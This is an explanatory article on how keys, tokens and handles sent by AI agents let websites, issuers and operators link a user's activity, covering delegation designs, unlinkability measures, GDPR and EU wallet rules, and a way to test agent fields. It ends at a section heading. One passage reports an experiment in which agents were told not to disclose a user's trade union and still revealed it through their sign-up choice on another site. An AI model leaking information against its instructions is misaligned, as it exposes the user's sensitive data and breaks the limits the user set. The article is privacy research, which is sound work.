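# How identifiers carried by AI agents let services track users, and how to prevent it

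## What a service sees when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal in several steps, such as searching a website, filling in a form and using the result to decide what to do next. Many agents now do this for a particular person. Website operators often want to know what an agent is and what it may do, so the agent sends them keys, tokens and reference numbers. If one of those values stays the same across two websites, operators who compare their records can work out that both visits were made for the same person. Privacy engineers call this linking, which means establishing that two actions belong to the same user, with or without learning the user's name. Unlinkability means that a stated set of parties cannot do this better than by guessing.

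The user is the person an agent acts for. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent. A service is any website, API (an interface built for programs) or other agent that receives the agent's requests. An issuer signs the tokens or credentials that services accept, as Google does when someone clicks "Sign in with Google". A delegation credential is signed data that records what an agent may do for a user.

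Suppose an agent does four tasks for one user in a week. On Monday it goes to a clinic's booking site to book a cardiology appointment for after working hours. On Tuesday it searches a job board for jobs in another city, with instructions to keep the search from the user's current employer. On Wednesday it looks on an airline's site for a cheap same-day return flight to that city, with room in the cabin for a medical device. On Thursday it orders heart medicine from an online pharmacy, to arrive before the flight. Each service has a good reason to know about its own task but no obvious reason to know about the other three.

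The clinic, the airline and the pharmacy will learn the user's name anyway, and they could already match their records by name and date of birth. A shared identifier would make that matching exact and automatic. It would also let services link visits in which the user never gives a name, such as weeks of searching a job board.

### From an instruction to a log entry

For Monday's errand, the user types a sentence to the agent. The agent works out that it needs the clinic's booking site, and that the site shows open appointments only to patients with an account. The agent has two ways to get in.

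An agent can simply use the user's own login. It types the password or takes over a session the user has already opened, and the clinic's server treats its actions as the user's. Tobin South describes this as impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation (the body behind a widely used login standard). Services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions.

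The other route is delegation, usually through a protocol called OAuth. The agent sends the user to the issuer's login page with a list of the permissions it wants. The user logs in and approves the list. The issuer then gives the agent a token, which the agent attaches to its requests. The agent never handles the password, and the token can let it book appointments without letting it read test results.

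The clinic can verify a token that a program hands to it by using two cryptographic tools, hash functions and public-key signatures. A hash function turns any input into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly compute the input from the output alone, though anyone can guess likely inputs and check them. To make a public-key signature, the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, normally from its hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that a holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

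Both tools can weaken privacy by giving services a shared identifier for the user. If four services each store the hash of the same email address, they hold identical values and can compare them without seeing the address. A public key works as an identifier in the same way.

OAuth tokens are often JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a list of named statements, called claims, with the issuer's signature attached. The claims for Monday's booking might look like this.

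```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example",
  "sub": "user-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7f2c" },
  "aud": "https://clinic.example",
  "scope": "appointments:book",
  "exp": 1796033640
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `sub` the user, `act` the agent acting for the user, `aud` the service that should accept the token, `scope` the permission and `exp` the expiry time. The signature protects the claims against alteration but doesn't hide them, so anyone who receives the token can read every claim unless the issuer also encrypts it.

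In South's OpenID Foundation paper, delegation differs from impersonation in that the token carries both `sub` and `act`. A log can then record who gave the authority and which agent used it, which helps when something goes wrong. But the clinic now holds two identifiers where a password login gave it one, and if the issuer puts the same `user-48213` into the tokens for the job board, the airline and the pharmacy, all four services can join their records on it. According to the same paper, the traceability needed for audits also makes tracking across organisations possible.

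*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version of delegation. In authenticated delegation, a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. The proposal uses three tokens. An ID token, of the kind ordinary logins already use, describes the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent, with anything from a bare identifier to documentation of its capabilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two (for instance by including their hashes) and sets limits and an expiry time. The delegation token may also include a summary of the agent's goal, so the service can direct the agent to the right page.

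The word "specific" in that definition raises a privacy problem. The clinic needs to know whose appointment it is booking, but the job board only needs to know that someone with the right to search sent the agent. A token that identifies one person gives the job board more information than it needs. South and colleagues also warn that the issuer can follow an agent from service to service, because it takes part in every login. They suggest per-service pseudonyms, which are identifiers that stay the same at one service but differ between services, and acknowledge that these add complexity.

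With its token in hand, the agent sends the request. Some operators now sign the request itself as well, using a method called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set it out in a draft for the IETF, the body that writes much of the internet's technical rulebook. Simplified, and with invented values, Monday's request looks like this:

```
GET /slots?specialty=cardiology&after=17:00
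Host: clinic.example
Authorization: Bearer <the JWT above>
Signature-Agent: a="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: a=(...);keyid="pX3v...";expires=1796030340
Signature: a=:k9Qe...:
```

The `Signature-Agent` line holds the web address at which the operator publishes its public keys, and `keyid` is a hash of the key in use. The clinic fetches the key and checks the signature, but learns little more than that whoever holds a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised, and that their protocol neither authenticates human users nor defines delegation. They also warn against tying a key to one individual, because services could then use the key to track that person.

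The clinic's server answers with a list of free slots and writes a line in its log, perhaps with these fields:

```
2026-11-30 09:14:00  203.0.113.40
GET /slots?specialty=cardiology&after=17:00
signer=operator.example  key=pX3v...
user=user-48213  agent=agent-7f2c  scope=appointments:book
```

Any linking starts from log lines like this one. The network address is the operator's if the agent runs in a data centre. The signer and key may be shared by everyone who uses the same product. The user and agent values are specific to one person. If the other three services log the same values, anyone with access to two of the logs can join their records, even months later.

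### Where the agent runs

How much a service can learn without any token depends on whose computer the agent runs on.

ChatGPT's cloud browser is a hosted agent. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it runs on a separate computer in the cloud with its own cookies and signed-in sessions, and takes nothing from the browser on the user's device. When a site requires an account, the user types the password into a form that passes it directly to the remote browser, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. The clinic therefore doesn't see the user's home network address or everyday cookies, but it does see the account if the agent signs in.

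Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, and its *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains why hosted agents make it hard for sites to single out abusive users. Sites have long told visitors apart by some mixture of network address, browser type, account and other technical fingerprints, so that they can slow down or block those who misbehave. This method works poorly for hosted agents because they reach sites from a small range of addresses and run on identical software and hardware. If a site blocks the address behind an attack, it may also block every honest user of the same product.

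So services have a legitimate reason to ask for something finer, and an identifier for each user is the easiest thing to request. Cloudflare argues that extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to their individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk". Shops also have a commercial reason to ask. The card network Visa announced a Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, partly so that merchants can maintain their customer relationships when agents do the shopping. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that agents using the protocol pass along "consumer recognition" data, which indicates whether the shopper has an account or has dealt with the merchant before.

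An agent on the user's own device sends requests from the user's network address, unless the user adds a VPN or something similar. Which cookies it sends depends on the setup. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that keeps its own state, and a Chrome extension that works inside the user's existing profile, with its cookies and open sessions. With the extension, a site that already recognises the user's browser will also recognise it when the agent is using it.

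Even when an agent runs on the user's own machine, its pattern of visits reveals a lot about its instructions to an observer on the network. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tests what an internet provider could infer from seeing which domains an agent contacts and when, but none of the content. The research agents visited 70 to 140 domains per query. From those traces alone, the attack recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the users' prompts, by the paper's own similarity measure, and up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions. These were laboratory traces, and the observer was on the network rather than at a service.

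A hosted agent moves that exposure to the operator, which runs the remote browser and can therefore link all four of the week's visits, whether or not the services share data.

### Why linked agent records reveal more than linked page visits

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (December 2026), the identity consultant Heather Flanagan points out that web tracking already lets companies draw inferences from the sites people visit. An agent's requests, she adds, may also show what the person was trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. In her example, web tracking might record that a traveller visited several airline sites. An agent's request could also reveal that they wanted a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding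 out.

In the week's errands, likewise, a person browsing the airline's site would click around and leave only a vague record of what they wanted. The agent may send the price ceiling, the date, the same-evening return and the medical device in its first request, because stating these constraints helps it get a useful answer. Anyone who combines that request with the job board's record can see the purpose of the trip, and the clinic's and pharmacy's records explain the device.

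Someone has to bear the cost when an agent overspends, and sites need to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. Flanagan argues that these purposes need different information, and that a service can often establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She doesn't argue that services should leave agents unidentified. Her argument directly challenges the "specific human user" in the definition of authenticated delegation, and she seems to be right for at least one of the four services.

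She compares the danger to cross-site tracking, whose best-known tool is the third-party cookie. An advertising company places content on many websites and stores a value in the visitor's browser. The browser returns that value whenever it loads the company's content on any of those sites, so the company can list which of them the browser has visited. Services can track an agent without such an intermediary, because each receives the identifier in the agent's token directly and can later compare it with another service's copy. The identifier is also harder to avoid than a cookie, because a service may refuse an agent that withholds its credential, while most pages still load after a person deletes a cookie.

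An agent can also carry information from one service to another without any identifier, which better tokens would not prevent. In an experiment in *AgentTell* (2026), agents read on one website which trade union the user belonged to, and were told not to disclose it elsewhere. They then registered the user for an event on another site, where they could sign up through one of several organisations or without one. Agents that had read the affiliation chose the matching union's sign-up option in 90.3% of sessions, and the event site's access log recorded the choice.

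### What is in use and what is still on paper

Some platforms already sign their agents' requests. In August 2025, Jin-Hee Lee's *The age of agents* announced that Cloudflare would recognise "signed agents", starting with ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells site owners that its cloud browser signs its outgoing requests, each with `https://chatgpt.com` as the signing party. The ticket seller SeatGeek has described checking ChatGPT's signatures to stop impostors from posing as the agent. A platform's signature identifies the product making the request but doesn't distinguish the user from the product's many other users. Agents also log in with the user's own password or through OAuth.

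Most of the detailed mechanisms for identifying agents and limiting their permissions are not settled. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, finds that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, deliberately leaves identity out of its scope, and that a more comprehensive IETF draft still leaves key security questions unresolved. Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly report in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that emerging industry standards cover authentication and broad permissions, while schemes that bind a user, an agent and a narrow permission together are largely research proposals. The three-token design is one of these proposals.

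So far, the claim that services will track people through agent identifiers is based on reasoning about designs. Flanagan presents such tracking as a risk. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) infers this risk from the design of a national identity layer for agents in China, in which each agent has one public identifier at every service. Services that pool their records could assemble a profile of everything the agent has done. The profile would contain no name, but the paper acknowledges that an agent booking one household's appointments reveals its user through what it does. Profiling has already reached agents in another way. *PromptPET* (2026) reports that agents are beginning to include advertising and tracking services designed to profile users. These trackers are built into the agent products and don't need to match identifiers across services.

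## Deciding who must not be able to link what, and measuring it

No token design can stop every kind of profiling, so a requirement such as "the agent must protect the user's privacy" is too vague to design against. A usable one names who might link, which actions they must not link, and what records they hold. For Tuesday's job search, a first version might read:

> The job board and the airline must not be able to tell whether a job search and a flight booking came from the same user, even if they pool all their logs.

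Designers should write such sentences before they choose a technique, because techniques differ mainly in whom they stop. Per-service pseudonyms, for example, stop two services from matching identifiers but may not stop the issuer that created them from doing so.

### The possible linkers

Five kinds of linker cover most delegation schemes. The right-hand column gives one defensible set of requirements for the week's errands.

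| Who links | What they can compare | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One service over time | Its own log lines from different visits | The clinic and pharmacy may link visits, since they keep patient records. The airline may link everything about one booking. The job board may not link one visit to the next unless the user opens an account. |
| Two services together | Both logs | No service may link its records to the job search. The clinic, airline and pharmacy can already match names, so the credential must not make matching easier. |
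| A service and the issuer | The service's log and the issuer's record of who received which token | The job board and the issuer may not trace a search to the user's account. |
| The operator alone | Everything a hosted agent does | Tokens can't prevent this. The operator must delete task records after a stated time, or the agent must run on the user's device. |
| An intermediary | Requests to every site whose traffic it handles | A company that handles traffic for the job board and the pharmacy may not link the two visits. |

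The intermediary is easy to forget. One example is a content delivery network, which answers requests for many websites to speed them up and filter out attacks, and usually decrypts the requests to do so. If the job board and the pharmacy use the same network, the company that runs it can see both tokens, although neither service has agreed to share anything.

An issuer can defeat a design that stops services from tracking users. An ordinary digital signature is a unique value, so services can recognise a user who shows the same signed credential twice. One remedy is batch issuance, in which the issuer supplies many copies of a credential, each with its own signature, and the user shows a different one each time. According to slides from HPI, a German computer science institute, this helps against services but fails if the issuer and a service collude, because the issuer can record which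 signatures it gave to whom.

Checking whether a credential is still valid can also expose the user. If a service has to ask the issuer each time, the issuer learns which service the user is dealing with and when, as Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*.

A party that could link records belongs on the list even if it has no reason to link them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European privacy regulators, cautions against relying on "lack of motivation", since motives change and identification can happen by accident or under outside pressure. The draft's list of parties to consider includes rogue employees, criminals and intelligence agencies. For a delegation scheme, that means treating two services as colluding even if they never intend to, because a thief who steals both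 databases can also join them. The EDPB also regards a contractual ban on re-identification as a complement to technical measures, because parties can revise or ignore contracts.

### Unlinkability as a guessing game

A requirement that certain parties "must not be able to tell" has to be expressed as a number before anyone can test it. Cryptographers do this by defining a game between a referee and an observer, who represents those parties.

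1. The referee flips a fair coin in secret.
2. On heads, one randomly chosen user performs both actions, say a job search and a flight booking. On tails, two different users perform one each.
3. The referee gives the observer everything the named linkers would have recorded.
4. The observer answers "same user" or "different users".

An observer who learns nothing useful is right half the time. The advantage measures how far it improves on that:

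```
advantage = | 2 × Pr[correct] − 1 |
          = | Pr[answers "same" if same user]
              − Pr[answers "same" if different users] |
```

The vertical bars take the absolute value because an observer who is reliably wrong could reverse its answers and be right. An advantage of 0 means guessing, and 1 means perfect linking. If both logs contain `user-48213`, the advantage is 1. If the observer is right 51% of the time, it is 0.02. The requirement for the job board and airline can now end with "with an advantage above 0.01", or another limit the designer is willing to defend.

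Preventing an attacker from linking with certainty would not be enough. A contributor to the IETF's *Privacy Terminology* discussion pointed out that this protection is mostly useless if the attacker can still link with strong probability.

The referee also has to decide what the users do. If every user sends the same scripted request, the game tests only the credentials. If users send their real requests, it also tests wording, timing and anything else that might leak. A scheme can pass the first version and fail the second, so the requirement should specify which version applies.

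*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, by Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), sets out the vocabulary for this subject, including three terms that are easy to confuse. Anonymity means that an observer can't tell which member of a group, called the anonymity set, performed an action. Unlinkability means that the observer can't tell whether two actions share a user. Pseudonymity means acting under a persistent identifier other than one's name. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, reusing a pseudonym in different contexts lets an attacker link all the data attached to it.

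Suppose the job board knows the user only as `jobseeker-91`. Each search may be anonymous, but the job board can link six weeks of searches made under that label, and if the user once uploads a CV, it can attach their name to the whole history. The clinic knows who its patient is, yet its records can still be unlinkable to the job board's.

How much of a user's activity a pseudonym links depends on where it is used. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* describes person pseudonyms, which stay the same everywhere; relationship pseudonyms, which vary by context; and transaction pseudonyms, which change with each interaction. The `user-48213` in Monday's token is a person pseudonym if the issuer sends it to all four services.

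### Counting candidates in bits

The game is a strict test, and a failing score doesn't show how much harm to expect. Suppose the agent discloses a value that splits users evenly into 1,024 groups. Two actions by the same user always match on it, and two actions by different users match about once in 1,024 times. The observer's advantage is therefore about 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. But among 50 million users, nearly 49,000 share any given value, so a match between two real logs is weak evidence by itself. The game starts from even odds that the two actions share a user, while the odds in real logs are usually far lower.

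Bits give a way to count the remaining candidates. One bit of information halves the field, so a value that a fraction *p* of users share carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. With *N* users and a value of *b* bits, about *N*/2ᵇ candidates remain. For 50 million users:

- 10 bits leave about 48,800 candidates.
- 20 bits leave about 48.
- 26 bits leave about 0.75, fewer than one.

The real user always remains, so the last figure is best read as the expected number of other people with the same value. A little under half of all users would have a unique value at 26 bits, and more than 99% would at 33 bits.

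The length of a value is a poor measure of how many bits it reveals. The `keyid` in Monday's request is a 256-bit hash, but if every user of the product shares that key, it carries no information about which of them sent the request. If each user has a separate key, the `keyid` identifies one person in 50 million, just as a six-character code would.

*N* is also easy to overstate. An operator may have 50 million users, but perhaps only 3,000 of them sent an agent to a cardiology clinic in this city this month. Twelve bits would then leave fewer than one candidate. Timing can shrink the group further.

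A combination of values can single out a person even if no one value does. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Agents can disclose such combinations without sending any identifier.

The clinic and the airline might both learn that the user lives in Barcelona, has set the agent to Catalan, and travels with a medical device. Suppose the product has 50 million users, and the first fact is true of one in 500 (9 bits), the second of one in 250 (8 bits), and the third of one in 2,000 (11 bits). Together the facts give 28 bits, and dividing 50 million by 500, 250 and 2,000 leaves 0.2 candidates, so the user looks unique.

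That sum is wrong, because Catalan speakers cluster in Barcelona. If half of the Barcelona users have chosen Catalan, then the language adds only one bit once the city is known. The correct rule adds what each attribute reveals given the ones before it:

```
bits(A and B) = bits(A) + bits(B given A)
```

Selecting for Barcelona leaves 100,000 users, adding Catalan reduces that to 50,000, and adding the medical device reduces it to 25, assuming that the device is equally common in every group. Together, the three attributes provide 21 bits of identifying information. Correlated attributes add less information, on average, than they would if they were independent.

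For a particular person, two correlated attributes can reveal more than they would if they were independent. Suppose 10,000 users live in Tallinn and independence would predict that 40 of them use Catalan. If only two do, those two are far more exposed than an average would suggest. A designer should therefore report the sizes of the smallest groups as well as the average size.

### Why a hashed email address still identifies its owner

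An attacker with a list of email addresses, from a customer database or an old breach, can identify a hashed address by hashing every entry until one matches. Services often propose to exchange hashed addresses because nobody can run a hash function backwards, but this attack doesn't require that. Adding a random-looking string, known as a salt, before hashing doesn't help if the attacker knows the salt, because the attacker can add it too.

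The attack is quick because there are far fewer plausible inputs than possible hashes. In a 2024 post, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, recalled a 2012 demonstration that a hashed Social Security number could be recovered in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. They estimated that recovering one now takes seconds.

The post also describes the FTC's 2022 case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. According to the complaint, BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of people seeking counselling, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly identified those people and used the information to target advertisements.

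Services can still track a user by a hashed identifier, even if nobody can guess the input. In its 2015 complaint against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through their phones, the FTC said that a hashed device number is still a persistent unique identifier.

Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders from checking their guesses, and using a separate key for each service can produce different values. But whoever holds the keys can still match those values. The result is therefore what the EDPB (2025) calls a pseudonym, which is data that someone can reconnect to a person using extra information such as a lookup table or a secret key.

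### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. It puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and some on processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Whether the GDPR applies to a pseudonym therefore depends on whether the pseudonym makes a person identifiable, and to whom.

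In January 2025 the EDPB (2025) took the position that pseudonymised data remains personal data if someone could attribute it to an individual using additional information. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually known as *EDPS v SRB*, ruled that whether such data is personal depends on who holds it.

The case began with the rescue of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that the board had not told them about the transfer. On 4 September 2025 the Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. It also held that the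 duty to inform people depends on what the controller could identify when it collected the data, so the board had to disclose the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

The ruling interprets the data protection regulation that applies to EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling also matters for private companies, because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way.

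Under the EDPB's July 2026 draft, the GDPR may still apply to a job board that holds only `jobseeker-91`. The draft defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others so that it becomes possible to treat them differently, and no name is necessary. In one of its examples, several websites send an advertising company page visits and a pseudonym derived from each visitor's device. The company links visits across the sites and uses them to choose advertisements. The EDPB considers those visitors identifiable to the company, although the company has no names, email addresses or network addresses. A job board that recognises `jobseeker-91` and tailors the results is doing something similar on one site.

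The draft's tests for anonymity resemble the measurements above. One criterion is whether any record has a unique combination of attributes. Another, as summarized in McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, is whether anyone could link the data to another dataset about the same person. Probabilistic links also count, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis. The legal threshold is that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality. This threshold has no numerical value and is looser than the cryptographic requirement that an adversary's advantage be close to zero.

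The definition is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Parliament had not yet settled its position then, and in mid-November Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned, so designers should work from the current text.

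The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation goes further by addressing unlinkability directly. It requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds credentials such as proof of age. Under Article 5a(16), the wallet's technical framework must keep issuers and other parties from obtaining data that would let them track or link a user's transactions, unless the user explicitly authorises it. The framework must also support techniques that ensure unlinkability where a credential doesn't require identifying the user. Batch issuance appears to fall short of the first requirement, since an issuer that colludes with a service can still link a user's transactions.

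Article 5b, as published on EUR-Lex, forbids services that rely on the wallet from requesting data they have not registered to request, or from refusing pseudonyms when no law requires them to identify the user. These rules would suit the job board well but help less at the clinic, which needs to know who its patient is anyway.

These rules have had little chance to work in practice. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from RIA, Estonia's information systems authority, gives the end of 2026 as the expected deadline for wallets. Early that year, the EU's cybersecurity agency found that no wallet had been deployed or certified, as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. In August, Germany was still working towards January 2027, with doubts about whether its full wallet would be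 ready, according to Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap*.

### Which duties reach the agent's operator

Neither regulation was written with AI agents in mind, so applying them to operators requires some inference. The clearest case is a hosted agent for private customers. The operator decides how the agent works and what it logs, which plausibly makes it a controller. The user probably isn't one, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity. As a controller, the operator would need a legal basis for its records, with stricter conditions for health data such as Monday's appointment. Under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, it would also have to tell users which services, or at least which kinds of services, receive their data, even if those services see only pseudonyms.

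If an employer deploys the agent and decides how the data is used, the operator looks more like a processor. It couldn't avoid a processor's obligations by arguing that it sees only codes, since the EDPB's draft assesses a processor's data from the controller's point of view. An operator that reuses the employer's task logs for its own purposes would probably become a controller for that use.

The operator's legal role is harder to determine when the agent runs on the user's own device. The operator may never receive the data, but it chooses which identifiers the software sends. The EDPB notes that, under EU case law, a party can be a joint controller without access to the data if it determines the purposes and means of processing. It is unsettled whether writing an agent's software counts as doing so.

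The wallet rules are even harder to apply to operators. Article 5b treats intermediaries acting for services as services and forbids them to store the content of a transaction. An agent acts for the user, so its operator could argue that the ban doesn't apply, even though the operator may see the same content. The regulation also calls for users to present credentials under their sole control, and it is unclear whether a hosted agent can present them that way while the user is asleep.

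## Checking agent keys, agent tokens and user handles

Once designers have decided which parties must not be able to link which information, they can check each field in an agent's requests against those requirements. They need to know whether the field holds the same value at two services and how many users share that value. If a user's value is the same across services and few other people share it, it works as a tracking identifier, whatever its intended purpose.

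### Recording and comparing the fields

The most direct way to answer the first question is to send the agent to websites that the tester controls. The tester sets up two sites on unrelated domains and opens two accounts with the agent's operator. Each account's agent visits both sites, and one of them returns a few days later. The sites record every header in full, and the tester decodes any tokens. For requests like Monday's, with the test sites standing in for the clinic and the job board, the records might look like this:

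| Field | User A, clinic | User A, job board | User B, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| `keyid` | `pX3v...` | `pX3v...` | `pX3v...` |
| `sub` | `user-48213` | `user-48213` | `user-60957` |
| `act.sub` | `agent-7f2c` | `agent-7f2c` | `agent-b81e` |
| `scope` | `appointments:book` | `jobs:search` | `appointments:book` |
| `Signature` | `k9Qe...` | `w2Rb...` | `Zt70...` |

Everyone sends the same `keyid`, so it can't distinguish one user from another. The same `sub` and `act.sub` values appear in user A's requests to both the clinic and the job board, but not in user B's requests, so the two services could join their records on either value. The `scope` depends on the errand. The signature changes with every request, so the services can't match on it, although whoever created it could have kept a copy.

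The return visit reveals per-service pseudonyms, which are identifiers that stay the same at one service but differ between services. The requirements for the week's errands allow these pseudonyms at the clinic, but at the job board only if the user opens an account.

A tester can't answer the second question with two test accounts. If an operator sorts its users into 1,000 groups and sends the group number, the two accounts will almost certainly get different numbers, and the field will look like a personal identifier. Only the operator or the issuer knows how many users share each value, so the tester has to ask for those counts, including the ones for the smallest groups.

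Values that look different can also be linked to the same user, for example if they are hashes of one email address with different known salts. The tester therefore has to find out who computes each value, how, and who holds any secret used to compute it.

### How many people share a signing key

With Web Bot Auth, the method used to sign Monday's request, privacy depends mostly on how the operator assigns keys. If all of a product's users share one key, a site can't use the key to tell them apart. Cloudflare's directory of signed agents works at roughly the product level, since Lee describes site rules that allow or block signed agents as a group.

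The anonymity set can be no larger than the operator's user base, because the `Signature-Agent` line reveals which product someone uses. For a start-up with 200 customers, that is already a lot to reveal. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for other companies' agents, plans to use Web Bot Auth to vouch for its customers' agents. Such a host could sign everything with one key or give each client company its own, but separate keys would reduce the anonymity set to each client's users.

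If the operator of a product with 50 million users gives each user a separate key, perhaps so that sites can block one abuser without blocking everybody, each user's anonymity set drops to one. Meunier and Major warned about this case. A service can't tell from a single request whether a key is shared or belongs to one user, because `keyid` is a hash either way.

As an intermediate arrangement, an operator might use 1,000 keys and permanently assign each user to one of them, for instance by region. Each key then covers 50,000 people and carries about 10 bits of identifying information. Within a smaller group, the key can still come close to identifying someone. If 3,000 of the product's users searched the job board this week, about three of them share any given key. Assigning a key at random for each request would avoid the problem, since the key would then be unrelated to the user.

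A key for each agent instance is harder to judge, because "instance" can mean a process that runs for ten minutes or an assistant that someone keeps for years. If each errand gets a new instance with a new key, the key links Thursday's visits to several pharmacies to compare prices, but it doesn't link them to Tuesday's job search. If the instance lasts all year, its key links the user's activity across that year, just as a user key would. A designer should write down the key's maximum lifetime and what ends it.

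Agents that run on users' own devices can't easily share one key. A hosted agent's private key stays on the operator's servers, but if the operator put the same key on every laptop, any customer could extract it and sign requests in the product's name. The operator could instead sign each request remotely, but it would then probably learn about visits it otherwise wouldn't see. Or it could give each installation its own key, but services could then use that key to link the installation's requests. Anonymous tokens exist partly to avoid these problems.

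### AAuth's agent identifiers

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes to give every agent an identity that any service can verify. The proposal is still early, and version 10 of the draft, from August 2026, lists its IETF working group as to be determined. Hardt begins by complaining that an OAuth client identifier issued by Google is meaningless at GitHub. This is a nuisance for developers, but it also gave users some accidental protection, because an identifier that is meaningless at other services can't be used to link their activity there.

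In AAuth, an agent provider (usually the operator) issues each agent instance a signed agent token. Shortened, and with invented values, Monday's might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://operator.example",
  "sub": "aauth:assistant.7f2c@operator.example",
  "ps":  "https://ps.example",
  "jti": "c41d...",
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "x": "m8Yt..." } },
  "iat": 1796029200,
  "exp": 1796115600
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the agent rather than the user, `cnf` holds the agent's public key, and `jti` is the token's serial number. The optional `ps` field gives the address of the user's person server, which manages the user's consent and can confirm who the user is. Agent tokens should last no longer than 24 hours. The one above is valid from 9 a.m. on Monday to 9 a.m. on Tuesday, so an agent that used it at the clinic and then at the job board before it expired would show both services the same serial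 number and issue time.

The draft's privacy considerations, in Section 15, are short and cover three topics. Hardt recommends that the person server give each service a different `sub` for the same user, to keep services from correlating users. Hardt also notes that the person server sees every authorization request in the modes that involve it, including which service the agent wants to reach. The third topic is who can read a mission, AAuth's approved description of a job. The section does not cover correlation through the agent's own identifier or key.

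That gap undoes much of the first recommendation. When a service needs to know about the user, the agent first presents its agent token, then fetches a second token from the person server. The second token carries the user's per-service `sub`, but the person server binds it to the same agent key. If the user keeps one agent for the whole week, the services end up with records like these:

```
clinic     user=a91c  agent=aauth:assistant.7f2c@operator.example  key=m8Yt...
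job board  user=e07b  agent=aauth:assistant.7f2c@operator.example  key=m8Yt...
```

The user values differ, as they should. The other two columns match, which is close to proof that the user is the same, because Hardt requires a person server to associate each agent with exactly one person. The rule is meant to provide accountability, but it also makes every agent identifier a pseudonym for one user, valid at every service.

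Hardt argues elsewhere in the draft that short-lived keys and per-service user identifiers limit long-term linking. Changing the key helps against a service that stored only the key. But the agent's `sub` is by definition stable across key changes, so a service that stored it can still link the agent's activity. Dividing the work among sub-agents doesn't prevent this either, because a sub-agent's identifier consists of its parent's name, a plus sign and a suffix, and its token has a separate field identifying the parent.

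An agent provider could issue a fresh identifier for each errand. The draft doesn't forbid this, and a companion document, IETF's *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance*, describes identifier strategies as patterns that providers may adopt or adapt. But a person server should treat an unfamiliar identifier as a new agent and make that clear on the consent screen, so the user would see an enrolment notice for every errand. People would quickly tire of that, and most providers will probably keep identifiers stable.

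The `ps` field needs a separate count of how many users share each value. If a large company runs the person server, millions of users may share its address, but if a user runs it at home under a private domain, the address identifies them. AAuth also explicitly allows self-hosted agents, whose `iss` has the same problem. This is awkward because people who host their own software often care most about privacy.

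An employer can run the person server too. If an employee then sends a work agent to the job board, the board sees a `ps` address that may well contain the employer's name. If the board asks for an authorization, the employer's server sees the request. The person server can also add an email address to the token, or a `tenant` value that identifies the user's organisation. Services that receive the same email address can use it to link their records of the user, even if each service gets a different `sub`.

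### Agent Auth Protocol's host key

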